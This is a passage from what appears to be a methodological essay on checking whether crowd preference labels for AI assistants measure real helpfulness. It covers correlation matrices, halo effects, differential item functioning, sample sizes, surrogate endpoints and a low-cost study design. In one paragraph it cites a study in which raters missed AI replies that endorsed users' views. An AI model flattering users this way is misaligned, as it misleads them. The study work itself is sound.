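| E accuracy | 0.12 | **0.24** | 0.10 | 0.41 | (0.73) | | | | |
| E harmless | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.24** | 0.28 | 0.35 | (0.73) | | | |
| O help | **0.18** | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.48** | 0.24 | 0.14 | (0.40) | | |
| O accuracy | 0.09 | **0.18** | 0.07 | 0.24 | **0.48** | 0.19 | 0.22 | (0.40) | |
| O harmless | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.18** | 0.14 | 0.19 | **0.48** | 0.15 | 0.18 | (0.40) |

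In this matrix, the crowd's labels mostly measure approval. The crowd's helpfulness scores correlate at 0.67 to 0.69 with its own accuracy and harmlessness scores, but at only 0.24 with the experts' helpfulness scores and 0.18 with improvement.

All the numbers come from a simple model in which every score has three parts:

score = a × quality + m × overall impression + error

The quality is the one the score is supposed to measure, and everything is in standard deviations. For the crowd, a is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so 9% of the variation in its scores comes from the quality (0.3²) and 64% from an overall impression (0.8²). The other 27% is error. If true helpfulness and true accuracy correlate at 0.5, the crowd's scores for them will correlate at

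0.3² × 0.5 + 0.8² ≈ 0.69

The experts have the opposite weights, with an a of 0.8 and an m of 0.3. If the crowd's weights matched the experts', the labels would be vindicated:

| | General approval factor | Labels vindicated |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of crowd scores | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Crowd scores for different qualities | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.28 to 0.41 |
| Crowd and expert scores for the same quality | 0.24 | 0.64 |
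| Crowd and expert scores for different qualities | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| Crowd score and outcome for the same quality | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Crowd score and outcome for different qualities | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

The crowd is equally reliable in both columns, so a developer who measured only reliability could not tell them apart.

One simple way to summarize the results is to count how often a quality's correlation across methods is higher than its correlations with other qualities in the crowd's scores. The labels pass none of the 12 comparisons in the first column and all 12 in the second. Real results are usually somewhere in between. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar count on the personality traits of simulated users. Measurements of the same trait by three different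 methods agreed more closely than measurements of different traits in 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset.

Crowd and expert scores could also agree closely without predicting the outcomes, perhaps because both groups are responding to the same polished writing. In a study that didn't measure outcomes, this agreement would look like strong support for the labels.

A strong general factor can also reflect real differences between answers, since some may be better in every way. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind many benchmark scores was largely a stand-in for model size. The back pain researchers can check for real differences using the expert and outcome data. If helpfulness and accuracy also correlated at about 0.7 in those data, after allowing for unreliability, the crowd's pattern would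 reflect the answers and not just a halo effect.

That check requires everyone to score the same conversations on comparable forms. Sunkavalli found that estimates of the halo effect for the same human essay markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another that included AI judges, so a developer can't compare the crowd's 0.69 with a figure from another study.

Harmlessness would be the hardest part of the matrix to fill in. Few people come to harm from one conversation about back pain, so the outcome would hardly vary. Researchers could include extra higher-risk cases, or have clinicians judge what would have happened if the person had followed the advice.

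### Lessons from matrices of benchmark scores

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a correlation matrix from existing scores for 17 systems that summarise news. Three experts had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each expert's coherence scores correlated with their own relevance scores at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as with other experts' coherence scores (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may therefore have been judging much the same quality when they scored coherence and relevance. An AI judge designed to score coherence did worse, because its scores matched the experts' fluency scores better than their coherence scores.

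In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on benchmarks for concepts such as reasoning, bias and refusal. They started with 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because of problems with the scores. A standard test of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, those that shared a scoring format tended to agree more than those that shared a concept, especially when an AI judge did the scoring.

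Existing benchmarks don't measure every concept in every format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the format. A study of preference labels can avoid this problem if it is designed from the start to measure all three qualities with all three methods.

### Testing whether groups understand "helpful" alike

The matrix treats the crowd as one group, but raters may understand "helpful" in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three ways to check this: testing for differential item functioning, comparing how scores group together in each population, and interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

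Differential item functioning means that people from two groups who are otherwise similar respond differently to a particular item. Suppose a study has raters with long-term back pain and raters who have never had it, and one answer is very sympathetic but offers little practical advice. The researchers first match raters by how many of the other answers they called helpful, so that they compare equally generous raters. They then check whether the two groups still rate the sympathetic answer differently.

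| Raters who called the other answers helpful | Long-term pain: called this one helpful | No history: called this one helpful | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half the time | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.25 |
| Most of the time | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the odds of calling the sympathetic answer helpful are 60 to 40 (1.5) for raters with long-term pain and 40 to 60 (0.67) for the other group, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the rows into one ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that matched raters treat the answer alike. Here, raters with long-term pain have more than twice the odds of calling it helpful.

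An overall difference between groups isn't enough to show that they understand the word differently, because one group may just be more generous. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied this test to AI models on a safety benchmark. Closed and open-weight models had quite different average scores, but no item stood out once the researchers matched the models and corrected for the number of tests. When they compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, 13 of 398 items stood out, but nearly all of those differences disappeared when they scored each type of item separately. The back pain researchers should therefore match raters separately on factual and emotional questions. Otherwise, mixing the two types could produce what looks like a difference in how raters understand the word.

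Testing many answers also produces false alarms. With 398 items and the usual 5% cutoff, about 20 would stand out by chance.

Researchers could ask raters beforehand whether they mainly want information, encouragement or a plan, and compare those groups. This may be more useful than dividing raters by age, sex and politics. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the study of harm ratings whose data Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed, a model based on raters' traits and combinations of those traits explained only about 7% of the variation in scores.

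Once an answer stands out, the researchers still have to find out why. They could give half of each group a written definition of "helpful". If the gap closes among the raters who got the definition, the groups had probably understood the word differently. If it remains, the groups may want different things from an assistant. Interviews can also help, but raters should be asked what the question means to them before they choose an answer. Wu's experiment with switched choices suggests that asking them to justify a choice afterwards is less reliable.

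### How many people and comparisons the study needs

Sample sizes depend on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The calculations below use the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the study has an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. Together, these give 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

To detect a correlation of r between ratings and outcomes, the study needs approximately

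n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the uncertainty about a correlation easier to calculate. For a correlation of 0.2, n is about 194 conversations, each with a different person. For a correlation of 0.1, it is about 783.

To tell whether raters choose A 55% of the time or just 50%, the study needs

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

comparisons, and they must be independent. Choices by one person tend to resemble each other, so 20 choices from one rater contain less information than one choice each from 20 raters. If the correlation between one rater's choices is 0.05, the study needs 1.95 times as many (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1,530 comparisons from 77 raters.

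Comparing outcomes requires more people. If improvement has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the half-point threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting that difference takes about 392 people per assistant. To allow for a fifth of them not reporting back, the researchers should recruit 490 per assistant. Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size Conlon and Schwardmann found, would take almost 1,100 people per assistant if each person contributed one result.

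### Why a ranking needs many assistants

Suppose the study finds that A is both better liked and more helpful than B. The company can now make its claim about A and B, but one pair is hardly any evidence for the much broader claim people use leaderboards to support, that assistants with more votes are generally more helpful. Even if votes had nothing to do with benefit, the better-liked assistant would be the more helpful one half the time. Testing A and B on a million users would give a more precise result for that pair but no evidence about other pairs.

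Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks and strokes would take years.

A measurement can be associated with risk in individual patients and still be a bad guide to which treatment saves lives. Doctors once hoped to prevent deaths after heart attacks by using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* summarises the trial that tested this idea in 1,498 patients. The researchers stopped it early, after an average of ten months per patient, because patients taking the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those taking a placebo.

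*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for two kinds of evidence, first that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and second that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve outcomes more. A meta-analysis of randomised trials provides the second kind for blood pressure. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* notes that a single trial can provide the first kind, but the second requires a meta-analysis of several trials.

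For a leaderboard, votes are the surrogate and each assistant is a treatment, so the number of assistants determines how well researchers can estimate the relationship between votes and benefit. By the sample-size formula for correlations, detecting a correlation of 0.7 takes about 14 assistants, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 29. The assistants should also come from different developers, because related models tend to resemble each other. Desai and colleagues' 53 models belonged to 31 families, and the researchers accounted for this resemblance when they calculated uncertainty.

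Each assistant still needs many users, because individual recoveries vary far more than assistants' averages do. Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 users per assistant, only a third of the variance in the measured averages would come from true differences between assistants. With 400 users per assistant, that share would rise to 80%, but a study of 30 assistants would then need 12,000 users.

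With that much data, researchers could also estimate how large a lead in votes must be to predict any benefit. Cancer researchers call the equivalent figure a surrogate threshold effect, as *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* explains. Researchers might find, for example, that a 52% win rate on a leaderboard doesn't predict users' outcomes but a 65% win rate usually means better advice.

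### What researchers have done so far

No published study appears to have applied the full design to preference labels. Several have carried out parts of it:

| Study | How it measured quality | Outcomes for users | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Experts and automatic scores | None | 17 summarising systems |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Lay people, experts and AI judges | None | One model with three personas |
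| Conlon and Schwardmann | Users' own ratings | Decisions and accuracy | Two versions of a chatbot, and no chat |
| Desai and colleagues | Benchmark scores | None | 53 models |

*What Users Cannot See* comes closest to the crowd and expert parts of the matrix. Ordinary people used a simplified version of the experts' rubric, and a majority of them noticed the endorsement in only 18 of the 30 replies that both experts agreed endorsed the user's view. They rarely reported endorsement where the experts saw none. So telling raters what to look for didn't fully solve the problem. But the raters were judging replies to strangers' posts, and the researchers didn't follow up with the people who wrote the posts, so nobody knows whether the endorsement the raters missed did any harm.

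### When the criterion is also imperfect

A critic could object that when crowd scores don't match expert or outcome measures, those measures may be at fault. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* often disagreed about endorsement, and recovery from back pain depends on sleep, work and luck as well as advice.

An outcome measure with a lot of random error can still separate vindicated labels from approval labels if the sample is large enough. In the invented matrix, the outcomes have a reliability of 0.40 and the crowd scores have a reliability of 0.73. By the correction for attenuation, the two could not correlate above about 0.54 (the square root of 0.40 × 0.73), even if random error were the only fault in either. The vindicated labels correlate with the outcomes at 0.48, which is 89% of that ceiling, and the approval labels at 0.18, or 33%.

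Systematic error is harder to deal with. Experts may undervalue sympathy, and people who liked the assistant may report less pain out of loyalty. The best protection is to use criteria unlikely to share the same fault. A step counter doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the assistant, though it can't show whether people who walk more still hurt. If crowd scores disagree with the experts, the pain reports and the step counts, the labels are the most likely problem. If they match the pain reports but not the experts, the researchers should check the experts' rubric before blaming the crowd.

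### A small version

Cost is a fair objection to the full design, particularly for a ranking. At an assumed $20 per person, 12,000 users would cost $240,000, not including the cost of rating conversations. That is too much for most research groups, though it is about half of what Lambert describes as a small contract for preference data.

A team could start by testing a narrower claim, that one assistant's higher-rated answers leave people with less back pain. The prices here are also assumptions.

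| Part of the study | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People with back pain, with a follow-up after four weeks | 250 people at $20 | $5,000 |
| Crowd scores, three per conversation for 200 conversations, plus 10% repeats | 660 at $1 | $660 |
| Comparisons of counterfactual pairs | 784 at $1 | $784 |
| Two physiotherapists scoring 200 conversations | 40 hours at $80 | $3,200 |
| Total | | $9,644 |

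If a fifth of the participants didn't report back, 200 would remain, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. The 784 comparisons would be enough to test one feature, such as length, if each came from a different rater. The follow-up could be cheaper for coding advice, because the team could run hidden tests on each program and check a month later whether the code was still in use.

The small version has no group without an assistant, so it can't show that the assistant helps anyone. People with mild pain might give higher ratings and recover sooner whatever the advice, so the team should record each person's pain at the start and compare people who began at a similar level. A correlation near zero between ratings and recovery, with an interval that excluded anything above 0.2, would still be a good reason not to use those ratings to measure how helpful advice on back pain is.
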